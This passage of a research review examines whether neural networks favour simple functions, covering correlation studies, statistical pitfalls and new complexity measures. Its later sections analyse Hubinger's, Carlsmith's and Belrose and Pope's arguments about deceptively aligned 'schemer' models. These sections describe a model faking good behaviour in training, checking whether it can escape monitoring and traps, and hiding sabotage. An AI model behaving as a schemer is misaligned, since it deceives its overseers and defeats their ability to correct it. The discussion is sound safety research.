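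The study trained a ResNet18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, each with 27 combinations of settings and three random seeds per combination. For ResNet18, effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the generalization gap. Both sharpness measures had weaker correlations, and the size of the weights had a negative one. Among the CLIP models trained with mixup, effective degree was the only measure that correlated positively with the gap. The study analysed training recipes separately because a recipe such as mixup shifts both the gap and the scores. This was sensible, since mixup trains networks to respond linearly along the same kind of line used to compute effective degree.

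The 0.94 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it isn't comparable with Jiang's τ values. The four invented networks have a Pearson correlation of 0.8, although the measure is wrong about batch size every time. A high Pearson correlation over 27 combinations could hide a similar failure. Zhang and colleagues also reported only the best variant of each measure, choosing between two versions of effective degree and among several sizes of weight change for sharpness. This raises all the correlations somewhat, though probably not enough to explain the 0.94.

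### Predicting generalization and being selected by training

Training might not favour low values of a complexity measure even if the measure predicts the generalization gap perfectly. Correlation studies compare trained networks with one another, whereas the end-of-training claim is about how the function that training finds compares with other functions that fit the same data. Suppose those other functions have complexity scores of about 100. If every trained network scores between 9 and 11, training strongly favours low scores, but the small differences among the trained networks might be unrelated to their gaps. If the trained networks instead score between 80 and 120, the score could predict the gap perfectly even though training doesn't favour low scores.

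A measure can also predict the gap without affecting it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on its correct side. Its weights are small when the space between the classes is wide, and a bound on its error grows with the size of the weights. But multiplying the weights by ten after training makes the bound ten times as large and leaves every prediction the same. Training does select for small weights here, and their size can predict the error, but it doesn't affect the error.

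One way to test whether a complexity measure affects generalization is to add it to the training objective as a penalty. Zhang and colleagues did this with effective degree, and the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.8% to 90.8%. With a version of the penalty that doesn't use the correct labels, accuracy was 90.0%. Performance also improved on ImageNet, three language tasks and four video games. These results are better evidence than a correlation would be that lower effective degree helps, although a penalty can also change training in other ways.

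The result also counts against the idea that ordinary training already minimizes effective degree. If it did, the penalty would have changed little. Ordinary training could still have a weaker preference for low effective degree, but the experiments don't compare the trained networks with other functions that fit the data.

A penalty that doesn't help is harder to interpret. In the same experiment, two methods that steer training towards flat minima reached 87.85%, almost the same as ordinary training. Flatness might be irrelevant for this network, or ordinary training might already find minima that are flat enough. Jiang and colleagues warned in 2019 about this ambiguity, which arises because researchers can't remove gradient descent's existing biases.

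## Choosing the measure after seeing the results

Complexity measures can rank the same networks differently, so a researcher who picks the measure after seeing every ranking can often find one that supports the claim. The same goes for the other choices in a test of simplicity bias:

| Choice | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Measure | AND is simpler than the first-bit rule by average sensitivity and more complex by Fourier degree. |
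| Normalization | Multiplying a network's output by ten raises its effective degree tenfold but leaves the normalized version unchanged. |
| Output threshold | An output that waves between 0.2 and 0.4 becomes a constant with a cut-off of 0.5 and a row of stripes with a cut-off of 0.3. |
| Input region | Parity and the first-bit rule are the same function on inputs of the form (x₁, 0, b, b). |
| Encoding | The last bit is simpler than parity on ordinary bits and more complex on running parities. |
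| Baseline | Paren's networks learned an eight-bit parity on 16 input bits. Its average sensitivity equals that of a typical random table but is much higher than that of a function that memorizes the examples. |
| Networks compared | Sharper networks had larger generalization gaps among small convolutional networks and smaller gaps among CLIP models trained with mixup. |
| Direction of the prediction | On tabular data, accuracy peaked at low complexity for some datasets and at high complexity for others, and a researcher could present either as evidence that simplicity matters. |

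With only two options for each choice, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to test one claim.

### How often chance gives a positive result

A test at the 5% level gives a positive result 5% of the time when there is no real effect. If a researcher runs m independent tests, the chance of at least one positive result is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

This is 40% for 10 measures and 87% for 40, which is about as many as the largest correlation studies compute.

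Complexity measures usually overlap, which lowers these figures. The table gives the chance of at least one positive result if the test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation:

| Number of measures | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% | 13% |
| 40 | 87% | 57% | 18% |

Choosing among ten measures more than doubles the error rate, even when the measures have a correlation of 0.9. The error rate rises further when the measures disagree more, because each extra measure is then closer to an independent chance of success. Nobody knows in advance how strongly the measures will correlate, and therefore which column applies, because measures that agree on random networks may agree much less on trained ones.

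Psychologists studied this problem before machine learning researchers did. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 experiments that compared two groups with no real difference between them. A researcher who recorded two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, and also tested their average, found at least one false positive 9.5% of the time. Testing 20 observations per group, then adding ten more per group if the result was not significant, produced a false positive 7.7% of the time. Combining four such choices raised the rate to 60.7%. Training a few more networks with new random seeds whenever a trend falls just short of significance raises the false positive rate in the same way as adding observations.

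They also ran a real experiment with 20 students. After adjusting for the fathers' ages, they found that students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by birth date, than those who heard another song. The difference was significant at the 5% level.

Researchers who choose a measure after seeing the results are not necessarily dishonest. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, including themselves, readily admitted to dropping outcomes or conditions to reach significance. People thought it was "wrong the way it is wrong to jaywalk".

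Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one test, if different data would have led the researcher to a different test. For example, if a researcher sees in a plot that one measure gives a clean trend and tests only that measure, the 5% error rate no longer applies. They add, following Humphreys and colleagues, that the measure with the significant result may well be the least noisy one, but it is still a mistake to draw conclusions from that measure alone.

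Choosing the measure after seeing the results is most misleading when effects are small and there are few samples. Among 27 networks, two unrelated quantities have a correlation beyond ±0.38 about 5% of the time, but they practically never reach 0.94, the correlation for effective degree on ResNet18. Among 12 networks, the 5% threshold rises to ±0.58.

### A new measure for image classifiers

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, introduced a new definition of complexity because they found existing measures inadequate for large models. For a function with one input and one output, the definition is

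complexity = d · M_d / (M₀ + M₁ + … + M_d)

where M_k is the size of the k-th derivative and d is the order of the highest derivative. They give two reasons for it. Earlier work suggests that networks struggle to learn high-order derivatives, so functions with large ones should count as complex. They also object to total variation and similar measures, because a simple function with large outputs can score the same as a complex one with small outputs.

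The table makes the second reason easy to check by comparing the two measures for inputs between 0 and 1. Here, the size of a derivative is its largest absolute value, and d is the highest order at which the derivative isn't zero. The last function is a zigzag with 1,000 teeth, each rising to 1 and falling back to 0.

| | x | 10x | x² | x³ | 1,000 teeth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 |
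| Derivative-based complexity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.125 | just under 1 |

The new definition correctly treats x and 10x alike. It also makes x³ more complex than the function with 1,000 teeth, because the teeth are made of straight lines, which have no nonzero derivative above the first. The definition formally excludes functions with kinks, including ReLU networks. Networks with smooth activations generally have nonzero derivatives of every order, so d has no finite value for them.

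Chang and colleagues did not apply the definition to real networks, since a large model's derivatives are hard to obtain. Instead, they split images into coarse, medium and fine detail (low, middle and high frequencies), blended one kind of detail in an image towards that of another image, and recorded how much the network's score for the label changed. Their measure is the sensitivity to coarse detail divided by the sensitivity to fine detail, and they treat a higher ratio as simpler.

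They compared this ratio with one earlier measure, based on total variation, in CLIP models that they had trained further on CIFAR-10. In models with a ResNet image encoder, they replaced ReLU with a version that becomes smoother as a setting β falls from 1. They expected this change to strengthen simplicity bias.

| β | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier measure, ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
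| Ratio, ResNet-50 | 1.59 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 2.39 | 2.42 |
| Earlier measure, ResNet-101 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ratio, ResNet-101 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

They set the earlier measure aside because it showed no consistent trend. The ratio rises steadily for ResNet-50 but dips for ResNet-101 at β = 0.8. They attribute the dip to possible numerical instability.

The ratio measures sensitivity to coarse detail relative to fine detail, while the definition is about having small high-order derivatives. The first property may well matter for image models, but it is different from the second. For example, a classifier that alternately adds and subtracts neighbouring pixels and one that adds up all the pixels are both linear, so both are as simple as possible by most function-space measures. But the first classifier responds almost entirely to fine detail and gets a ratio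 near 0, while the second gets a very large ratio.

The direction of the prediction was also flexible. With smoother activations, the ResNet models did better on new data from different sources than the training data, but worse against most attacks that use the model's gradients to alter images. Chang and colleagues conclude that different tasks prefer different strengths of simplicity bias. This may be true, but if the preferred strength is whatever worked best, no result could contradict the conclusion. They also reported accuracy at the best β for each combination of eight datasets and two pretrained models. Because the original ReLU was one of the options, accuracy could not have fallen, and it rose in 12 of the 16 cases and stayed the same in four.

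### One score for designing networks

In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a complexity score to help design networks for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. SimBa combines residual connections, layer normalization and a step that rescales each input using its running average and variance. The score is the Fourier measure from *Neural Redshift*, inverted so that higher means simpler and averaged over 100 networks with random weights. Lee and colleagues did not score trained networks because the data in reinforcement learning keep changing. This assumes that architectures keep their complexity ranking through training, as Teney and colleagues had proposed.

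On simulated humanoids and dogs, adding residual connections to a plain network raised the average total reward by 50 points, adding layer normalization raised it by 150, and using all the components raised it by 550. Plain networks got worse as they grew from 0.1 to 17 million weights, while SimBa improved.

None of this depends on whether the Fourier score is a good measure of simplicity, but the explanation that SimBa works because it prefers simple functions does. Lee and colleagues tested that explanation with only one measure. They used a published measure and its original code, which left them less freedom than designing a new one would have. However, they evaluated it on inputs between −100 and 100, whereas *Neural Redshift* used −1 to 1.

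Removing the input-rescaling step went against the explanation, because it made the network simpler by the score but sharply reduced its rewards. Lee and colleagues suggest that the score can't reflect the benefit of this step, because the step corrects uneven inputs and the score uses an even grid. They then calculated the correlation between score and reward for only the architectures that include the step, and got 0.79. Over all 12 architectures it was 0.54, below the 0.58 threshold. The true threshold is probably higher, because eight of the 12 are variants between a plain network and SimBa and so are not independent.

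Zhang and colleagues' penalty on effective degree, a different measure, helped video-game agents on levels they had never seen, which gives the explanation some support.

### Refining a measure or selecting it

Changing a measure after seeing results can be the right decision. Dinh and colleagues proved that two networks can compute the same function yet have very different sharpness. That is a reason to redefine sharpness regardless of how the correlations came out, and anyone can check the proof without training a network.

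Chang and colleagues have a reason of this kind for part of their change, since total variation depends on the size of the output. But dividing total variation by the range of the output would also fix that, and their comparison doesn't include this simpler fix. They judged the two measures mainly by whether they followed β. If smoother activations don't make these models simpler, the measure that stayed flat as β changed was correct.

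Gelman and Loken describe a similar case in a study of arm size and political attitudes. An effect was not significant among American subjects until the researchers removed two survey questions that they considered unreliable for that group. Removing the questions may have been sensible, but the researchers did it after seeing the data. Readers can't tell from the published result alone whether they would have removed the questions if the effect had been significant with them included.

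Other evidence can help show whether a change of measure was justified. A dated plan shows which measure the researcher intended to use. A refined measure should also give the right answer in cases where the answer is known, and it should work on networks that weren't used to refine it. For SimBa, a researcher could score each network on the inputs that agents encounter. If the input-rescaling step made networks simpler on those inputs, separating the architectures that include it from the rest would look like a justified correction. If it didn't, 0.54 would be the fairer figure.

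### Safeguards, tried on these studies

Lee and colleagues could have committed in advance to the polynomial and compression scores from *Neural Redshift* alongside the Fourier score. Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of measures (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the measures are correlated. With ten measures, each test must be significant at 0.5%, which raises the correlation needed across 12 architectures from 0.58 to 0.75.

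Those three scores would have added little for SimBa, though, because they correlate closely on random networks. At least one measure should be able to give a different result from the others.

The sine network from *Neural Redshift* has no preference among frequencies, so it can serve as a control. It should get a much lower simplicity score than a plain ReLU network, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the score or the grid. The control must also suit the grid. Lee and colleagues placed 300 points along each side of a square 200 units wide, so the points are two thirds of a unit apart, and any wave that repeats more often than every 1.33 units would look like a slower wave.

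No CLIP-sized model is known to lack the bias toward simple functions, but Chang and colleagues could still have learned from simpler controls. One is to multiply a network's output by ten. This leaves their ratio unchanged but raises total variation, the earlier measure, tenfold, so the ratio passes this control and total variation fails it. The ratio fails another control, the alternating-pixel classifier.

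Simmons and colleagues recommend that researchers list every variable they collected, report every condition, and give results both with and without any data they excluded. Lee and colleagues followed the last rule by reporting both correlations, so readers can see that the stronger one depends on leaving out some architectures. Chang and colleagues printed the earlier measure's flat scores, so readers can judge whether it failed. Readers still can't detect measures that researchers computed but never mentioned. They also get an incomplete picture when a study reports only the best variant of each measure, as Zhang and colleagues did for effective degree and sharpness.

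If a researcher picks the best of 40 measures on one group of networks and tests only that measure on a new, independent group, the chance of a false positive in the second test is 5% again. The new architectures shouldn't be variants of the old ones. For SimBa, this would mean scoring several unrelated architectures and writing down the predicted order of their rewards before training them.

Chang and colleagues took a step towards confirming their ratio by applying it to three image encoders. It followed the expected trend in a vision transformer, where they changed the scale of the layer normalization, but less cleanly in ResNet-101. The ratio also ranks the two ResNets differently before and after further training. Calculated from average sensitivities across five datasets, it is about 0.54 for ResNet-101 and 0.47 for ResNet-50 before further training, but 0.57 and 1.59 afterwards. Zhang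 and colleagues came closer to confirming their penalty by settling its details on CIFAR-10 and then adjusting only its strength on other tasks.

A measure confirmed on new architectures may still be sensitive to the training recipe, so Zhang and Louis ask developers of new measures to test them under small changes in training.

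## Simplicity arguments about which goals training selects

Researchers can compute the scores discussed so far and check them against trained networks. One argument in AI safety applies simplicity bias to the goals an advanced AI system might acquire in training, which nobody can score yet. A system could perform well in training only because doing so helps it gain power later for its own goals. Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer, and other writers call the situation deceptive alignment. Many different goals could lead to scheming, and some of them are very simple, so training that favours simplicity might select one.

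### Hubinger's argument

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) set out the argument in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He assumes that developers train a model in such varied and difficult situations that it can do well only if it fully understands what they want. Three classes of model could then behave identically throughout training:

- An internally aligned model has the developers' objective as its own goal, and its weights spell out that objective.
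- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. Its weights contain a pointer, such as "whatever this person asks for", and its knowledge of the world supplies the rest.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal. It behaves well because training would otherwise change it before it could pursue that goal.

Hubinger compares them to three people who follow the Bible, an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God, Martin Luther because he is devoted to the book, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell. Mark Xu had already compared the same three classes in *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* (2020).

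Because the three classes behave alike in training, the inductive bias of the training process determines which one results. Hubinger splits a model into three parts and adds up the length of the code for each:

complexity = world model + optimization procedure + goal

Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned models all need the same world model (what the model knows) and the same optimization procedure (which works out what actions would achieve a goal), so they differ only in the code for the goal. An internally aligned model has to spell out everything the developers want. A corrigibly aligned model needs a pointer that picks out the right thing in every situation, which is difficult. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if a human hatched the egg. A deceptively aligned model needs only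 the simplest possible long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins.

As the developers' objective gets more complicated, the code for the first two goals gets longer, while the code for the deceptive goal stays the same length. If the objective is complicated enough, the simplest model that does well in training is therefore deceptive.

The argument doesn't establish the size of the gap. If each extra bit of code halves a model's probability, as it does for random programs, a gap of 10 bits makes deception about 1,000 times as likely as alignment. Hubinger thinks that developers could probably overcome a 10-bit gap, but that a 10,000-bit gap might require a very different way of training. He says it's unclear which figure is closer to the true one.

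He also limits the argument to complicated objectives, so he thinks a language model trained only to predict text is less likely to become deceptive. The argument also requires low path dependence, meaning that training ends at much the same simple solution whatever route it takes. His evidence for low path dependence includes grokking and the work by Mingard and colleagues comparing gradient descent with random sampling. For training that does depend on its route, he has a separate argument that doesn't rely on simplicity. He argues that turning a model's early, imperfect goals into long-term ones is a small change that quickly improves its performance.

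### Three senses of "simple"

Carlsmith examines the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and compares four classes of model that would get high reward. In the table's example, the developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is one training task from start to finish.

| Class | Goal | Why it does well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode | It has the intended goal |
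| Misgeneralized model | Something that goes along with the coins, such as reaching the right-hand side of the screen | Both goals lead to the same actions |
| Reward seeker | Reward in this episode | Coins bring reward |
| Schemer | Almost anything beyond the episode, such as gold coins for all time | Doing well now helps it gain power later |

Carlsmith then distinguishes three meanings of "simple". Re-writing simplicity, the sense Hubinger mostly uses, is the length of the program you would get by re-writing the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. That length depends on the language, and Carlsmith isn't sure whether the constant that bounds the difference between two languages matters here. It probably does, since the gaps he estimates are much smaller than the length of an ordinary interpreter.

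Parameter simplicity measures how few weights a network uses to carry out an algorithm. Carlsmith often prefers this sense of simplicity because it doesn't require translating the algorithm into an arbitrary language, and because weights are a resource that training has to allocate. He leaves open exactly how to count them.

Trivial simplicity treats "simple" as another word for "probable". If any of 1,000 people in a town could be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simple in this sense because it starts with a probability of about one half. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is less simple. Occam's razor is the claim that hypotheses that are simple by some independent standard are more probable, whereas trivial simplicity makes this true by definition. Someone who calls schemers simple because most well-performing models would be schemers is using the trivial sense,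 so the word adds nothing to the claim that schemers are numerous.

Carlsmith suspects that the theorem connecting a function's probability to its program length may be close to trivial too, because the likely outcomes of any probability distribution can be given short codes. He finds the experiments that used Lempel-Ziv complexity more informative.

He doesn't want to assume simplicity realism, the view that all these measures imperfectly track one objective property. His impression is that different measures often agree, but he says this could have many explanations. One possible explanation is that many random networks compute nearly constant functions, which are simple by almost any measure. Without simplicity realism, the argument needs a specific measure and evidence that training favours low scores on it.

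Carlsmith describes two ways training could favour simplicity. In the "contributors to reward" frame, training selects only for reward, and a simple goal helps because it leaves more weights free for other uses. In the "extra criteria" frame, training favours simple models even when they earn no more reward. He finds the first more convincing. The usual explanation for the second is that simple functions tend to fit the world, but he points out that this doesn't carry over easily to goals, because a goal has nothing to fit unless some goals are objectively correct.

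### The size of the advantage

Carlsmith estimates how many weights a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. If a model has a trillion weights and uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, those concepts take up at most ten billion weights. If it represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most about a million weights. A schemer whose goal took up a single weight would then save at most 999,999 weights, or about a millionth of the model.

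The figure of a million weights per concept is an average, so a particular concept could take more. But Carlsmith considers the estimate conservative. An unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words, and with that many concepts the average would be 20,000 weights.

The simplicity advantage is probably much smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to know what its developers want and play along. All the models therefore represent the concept in their world models, and the remaining complexity is that of making it a goal. Hubinger describes this as a pointer, in effect "go for that". Carlsmith asks why a pointer to a complicated concept should be more complex than a pointer to a simple one. The Japanese aesthetic idea of wabi-sabi, which values imperfection and impermanence, may be harder to represent than pleasure, but once a model has both concepts, it isn't obvious that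 pursuing one takes more weights than pursuing the other.

A goal that motivates scheming could take fewer bits to specify if concepts were stored in a numbered database, with lower numbers for some than for others. Suppose the developers' objective is number 12,634, reward is number 35,364, and some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100. In binary, the developers' objective takes 14 digits, reward takes 16, and the scheming goal takes at most 7. The scheming goal therefore saves at least 7 bits compared with the developers' objective and at least 9 compared with reward. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best form of the simplicity argument, though he warns against relying on the database picture.

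He also gives a rough upper limit on how many weights a schemer could save. A model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, can give each one a 50-digit binary address. If pointing to the simplest non-scheming goal takes an average-length address and each digit takes one weight, the schemer saves at most 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

Whether 50 is a small number depends on how training selects for simplicity. If simplicity matters only because spare weights can be used to get more reward, 50 weights in a trillion are negligible. If every extra bit halves a model's probability, 50 bits make the schemer about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Carlsmith doesn't accept the halving rule as a description of gradient descent. He also argues that even large ratios might be easy to overcome. If one step of gradient descent can rule out half of the possible goals, 100 steps can overcome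 odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But those steps can favour a non-schemer only if it has some advantage that training responds to, such as slightly higher reward.

If training strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, it would produce models that pursued hydrogen, even if every training task was about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. Someone could reply that concepts that come up often in training are simpler for the model to pursue, but that would also make the developers' objective and reward simpler, which weakens the argument for schemers.

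### The argument under four measures

The table compares a schemer with a model whose goal is the developers' objective, using the figures above and Carlsmith's estimate of the computation time required.

| Measure | What the schemer saves or pays | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Program length, with the goal written out in full | Saves the whole description of the objective | Gets stronger as the objective gets more complicated |
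| Parameters used to represent the goal | Saves at most about a million in a trillion (0.0001%) | Shrinks, but still favours schemers |
| Cost of pointing to an existing concept | Saves at most about 50 parameters in a trillion | Nearly disappears, unless each bit halves the probability |
| Computation time | Pays about 10 steps in 10,000 (0.1%) | Reverses |

Measuring simplicity by program length gives a large advantage only if the goal's description has to repeat what the world model already contains. If the program can refer to the developers' objective by name, that objective also adds only the length of the reference.

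Computation time counts against schemers because they have extra reasoning to do, and Carlsmith lists three kinds. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, which he expects to be fairly easy. It also has to check whether it can safely stop pretending, which he expects to be harder when developers monitor the model closely and set traps for it. Finally, it may choose to sabotage its developers' work in the meantime, and it would then have to work out how to hide it.

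Carlsmith bases his estimate on a hypothetical network with 1,000 layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. That is 1,000 times the share of weights saved in the estimate for honesty, and he concludes that the burden of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

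Comparing these two percentages assumes that 1% of a network's computation matters about as much as 1% of its weights, which nobody has established. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A network could do some of the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or remember its conclusion instead of deriving it again each time. He also thinks both effects could easily be smaller than the noise from choices such as when to stop training.

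A schemer's extra reasoning might require more weights as well as more time. Hubinger says that it doesn't, because a schemer works out what its developers want while it runs, so the result never has to be stored in its weights. Carlsmith thinks the reasoning itself could require extra weights, in which case part of the disadvantage in speed would become a disadvantage in complexity.

Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but expects simplicity to matter more than speed as models improve. Part of his evidence is double descent, in which a model's error on new data rises as the model grows, peaks at about the size where it can just fit its training data, and then falls again. The smallest model that fits the data does the least computation but generalizes worst. Hubinger concludes that real data follow simple rules rather than rules that are fast to compute. Carlsmith relays Rohin Shah's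 objection that current models don't fit their training data.

The interpretation of double descent also depends on the choice of complexity measure. Hubinger treats the smallest model as the fastest one, but it also has the fewest weights. Someone who measured a network's complexity by its number of weights could cite the double descent curve as evidence that simple networks generalize badly. Carlsmith's measure counts only the weights that an algorithm uses, and a large network might use few of them, so the curve doesn't settle whether parameter simplicity helps.

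### Belrose and Pope's parody

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope responded to Carlsmith's report in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly criticize the counting argument, according to which training will probably produce a schemer because more schemers than non-schemers would do well in training. They show that the same reasoning implies that networks should always overfit.

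Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training set. Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly every new problem, yet the trained network generalized. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities.

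They make three points against the simplicity argument. First, if "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, it just means "likely", which is Carlsmith's trivial sense. Second, if it refers to the biases that networks really have, they think the evidence points away from scheming. For example, networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it can get away with it. Third, the simplicity argument can also be parodied. An overfitting network can do something very simple outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalizes has to do something complicated there. By the same reasoning, overfitting should be simpler, so the argument wrongly implies that training should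 prefer it.

Carlsmith replied in the comments that a function doesn't seem simple if it fits the training data and then switches to something completely different on new data. Measuring simplicity by program length supports him, because a program that always adds correctly needs only `a+b`, while one that adds correctly on the 992 training problems and returns 0 otherwise has to record which problems those were. That record takes about 18,000 bits if the problems were chosen at random.

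The parody's premise can be true by other complexity measures. In Paren's parity experiment, for example, the memorizing function had lower average sensitivity and entropy than the true rule, but the networks learned the true rule. The parody is therefore a good objection to the view that training minimizes sensitivity or entropy, but a poor objection to the view that it minimizes program length.

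Belrose's later work gives another reason to reject the premise. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that randomly drawn weights would land in the region around a trained network where the outputs stay nearly the same. They treat a smaller region as a sign of a more complex network. Networks that overfit and generalized badly had smaller regions, so they were more complex by this measure.

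This method probably couldn't settle the question about goals. For a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated chance was one in 10 to the power 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. A difference of 50 bits would be tiny in comparison, and the simplest version of the estimate can be too low by millions of orders of magnitude.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that the parody counts the wrong things. He uses the machine from the coding theorem, which reads its program from random bits, so an n-bit program has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose a pattern takes 100 bits to program, and a memorizing program takes 200 bits before it starts choosing answers for new inputs. The pattern has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while the memorizing programs together have at most 2⁻²⁰⁰, however many ways there are to choose those answers.

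The same count can favour deception even when the simplest aligned goal is shorter than any deceptive one. Suppose, for illustration, that the aligned goal takes 30 bits, while a deceptive goal takes 20 bits to state that there is some long-term goal and another 40 to specify which one. Any particular deceptive goal then takes 60 bits, so it's far less likely than the aligned goal. But if all the choices for the last 40 bits lead to scheming, the deceptive goals together have a share of 2⁻²⁰, about 1,000 times the aligned goal's 2⁻³⁰. Hubinger thinks that even the simplest deceptive goal is probably simpler than the aligned one.

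This answers the parody because it predicts that networks will learn to add and may still scheme. Hubinger even argues that the absence of overfitting is the reason to worry, since it shows that training finds simple strategies that account for a lot of data, and deception could be one of them.

Belrose objects that giving exponentially more weight to short programs is a substantive assumption rather than indifference, and that there is no reason to expect reasoning about Turing machines to apply to neural networks. She says she always uses "simple" relative to some prior, whereas Hubinger seems to treat Kolmogorov complexity as the word's only meaning. Hubinger responds that the weighting follows from treating each new bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. He adds that one should pick the Turing machine whose biases are closest to those of real networks. This concedes much of Belrose's point,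 because nobody knows which machine that is, and the choice can change which goals are simple.

Carlsmith defends a weaker version that he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to think training avoids it. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If nothing else is known about Bob, a Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. Learning that Bob played golf, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change that guess much.

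The fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if it reveals a preference that schemers don't satisfy. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence of such a preference could quickly outweigh any counting argument. Belrose and Pope think they already have enough evidence to put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### From small functions to goals

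The experiments on small functions partly support Belrose and Pope. Networks trained on seven-bit rules don't pick uniformly among the functions that fit their training data, so counting functions is a poor guide to what training will produce. Hubinger's count of programs doesn't follow from the experiments either. Random ReLU networks almost never compute parity on many bits, even though a short program can compute it. A goal that takes few words to state could be just as hard for a network to acquire.

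Function-space scores can't separate schemers from training saints on the training data, where both give the same outputs. The two differ in situations that training doesn't cover. In the closest experiments, by Abbe and colleagues, transformers learned a lower-degree rule that failed on the withheld inputs. This shows that training can produce an unintended rule because it's simpler by some measure. It's evidence for misgeneralization in general rather than for scheming, because none of those networks had a goal or a reason to hide one.

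Belrose and Pope's point about frequency also depends on the measure. A schemer that behaves badly on one input in a million resembles the 20-bit AND, which is very simple by average sensitivity and as complex as possible by Fourier degree. A training bias toward low average sensitivity would barely penalise such a rare betrayal, while a bias toward functions that are simple in the worst case would penalise it heavily. Transformers in the withheld-region experiments often preferred low-degree functions, which would count against schemers, but that preference varied with the encoding and the learning rate.

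### Later versions and evidence from trained models

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a stronger claim than Hubinger's, because it doesn't require the aligned and misaligned models to do equally well in training. Even if only perfectly aligned behaviour fits the data best, a bias towards simpler solutions could favour one that fits slightly worse. The paper draws on singular learning theory, in which a Bayesian learner can favour a solution with a slightly higher loss if its local learning coefficient, λ, is lower. Suppose an aligned solution has a λ 1,000 higher than a misaligned one and a loss 0.001 lower per example. The learner favours the misaligned solution until it has seen about 17 million examples. As before, this applies to real training only if gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner.

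*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, relies on a different bias. It suggests that networks tend to learn robust, high-level representations, and that goals expressed in those terms would extend naturally to longer time horizons. It rates this route to deceptive alignment as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's inductive biases and how people use it.

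The most relevant evidence from trained models concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a language model further on harmful examples from one narrow area makes it misbehave in many unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) compares this general solution with a narrow one, in which the model misbehaves only in the area it was trained on. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict emergent misalignment, which suggests that it is hard to reason about these biases from first principles.

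*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the general solution reaches a lower training loss for a given weight norm and that random changes to its weights do less damage. To get the narrow solution, the researchers had to add a penalty, and when they removed it and kept training, the model went back to the general solution. Here, weight norm and sharpness both favor the solution that training selects.

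In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for models that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. They found no strong case of one, although other methods might. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is more fragile than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an effect of response lengths in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

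These models misbehave openly, so they aren't schemers. The result could also count against scheming. If a general disposition is simpler than a conditional one, training for good behaviour might more easily produce a model that behaves well everywhere than one that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave. But a schemer's goal is general even though its behaviour is conditional, and the experiments don't separate goals from behaviour.

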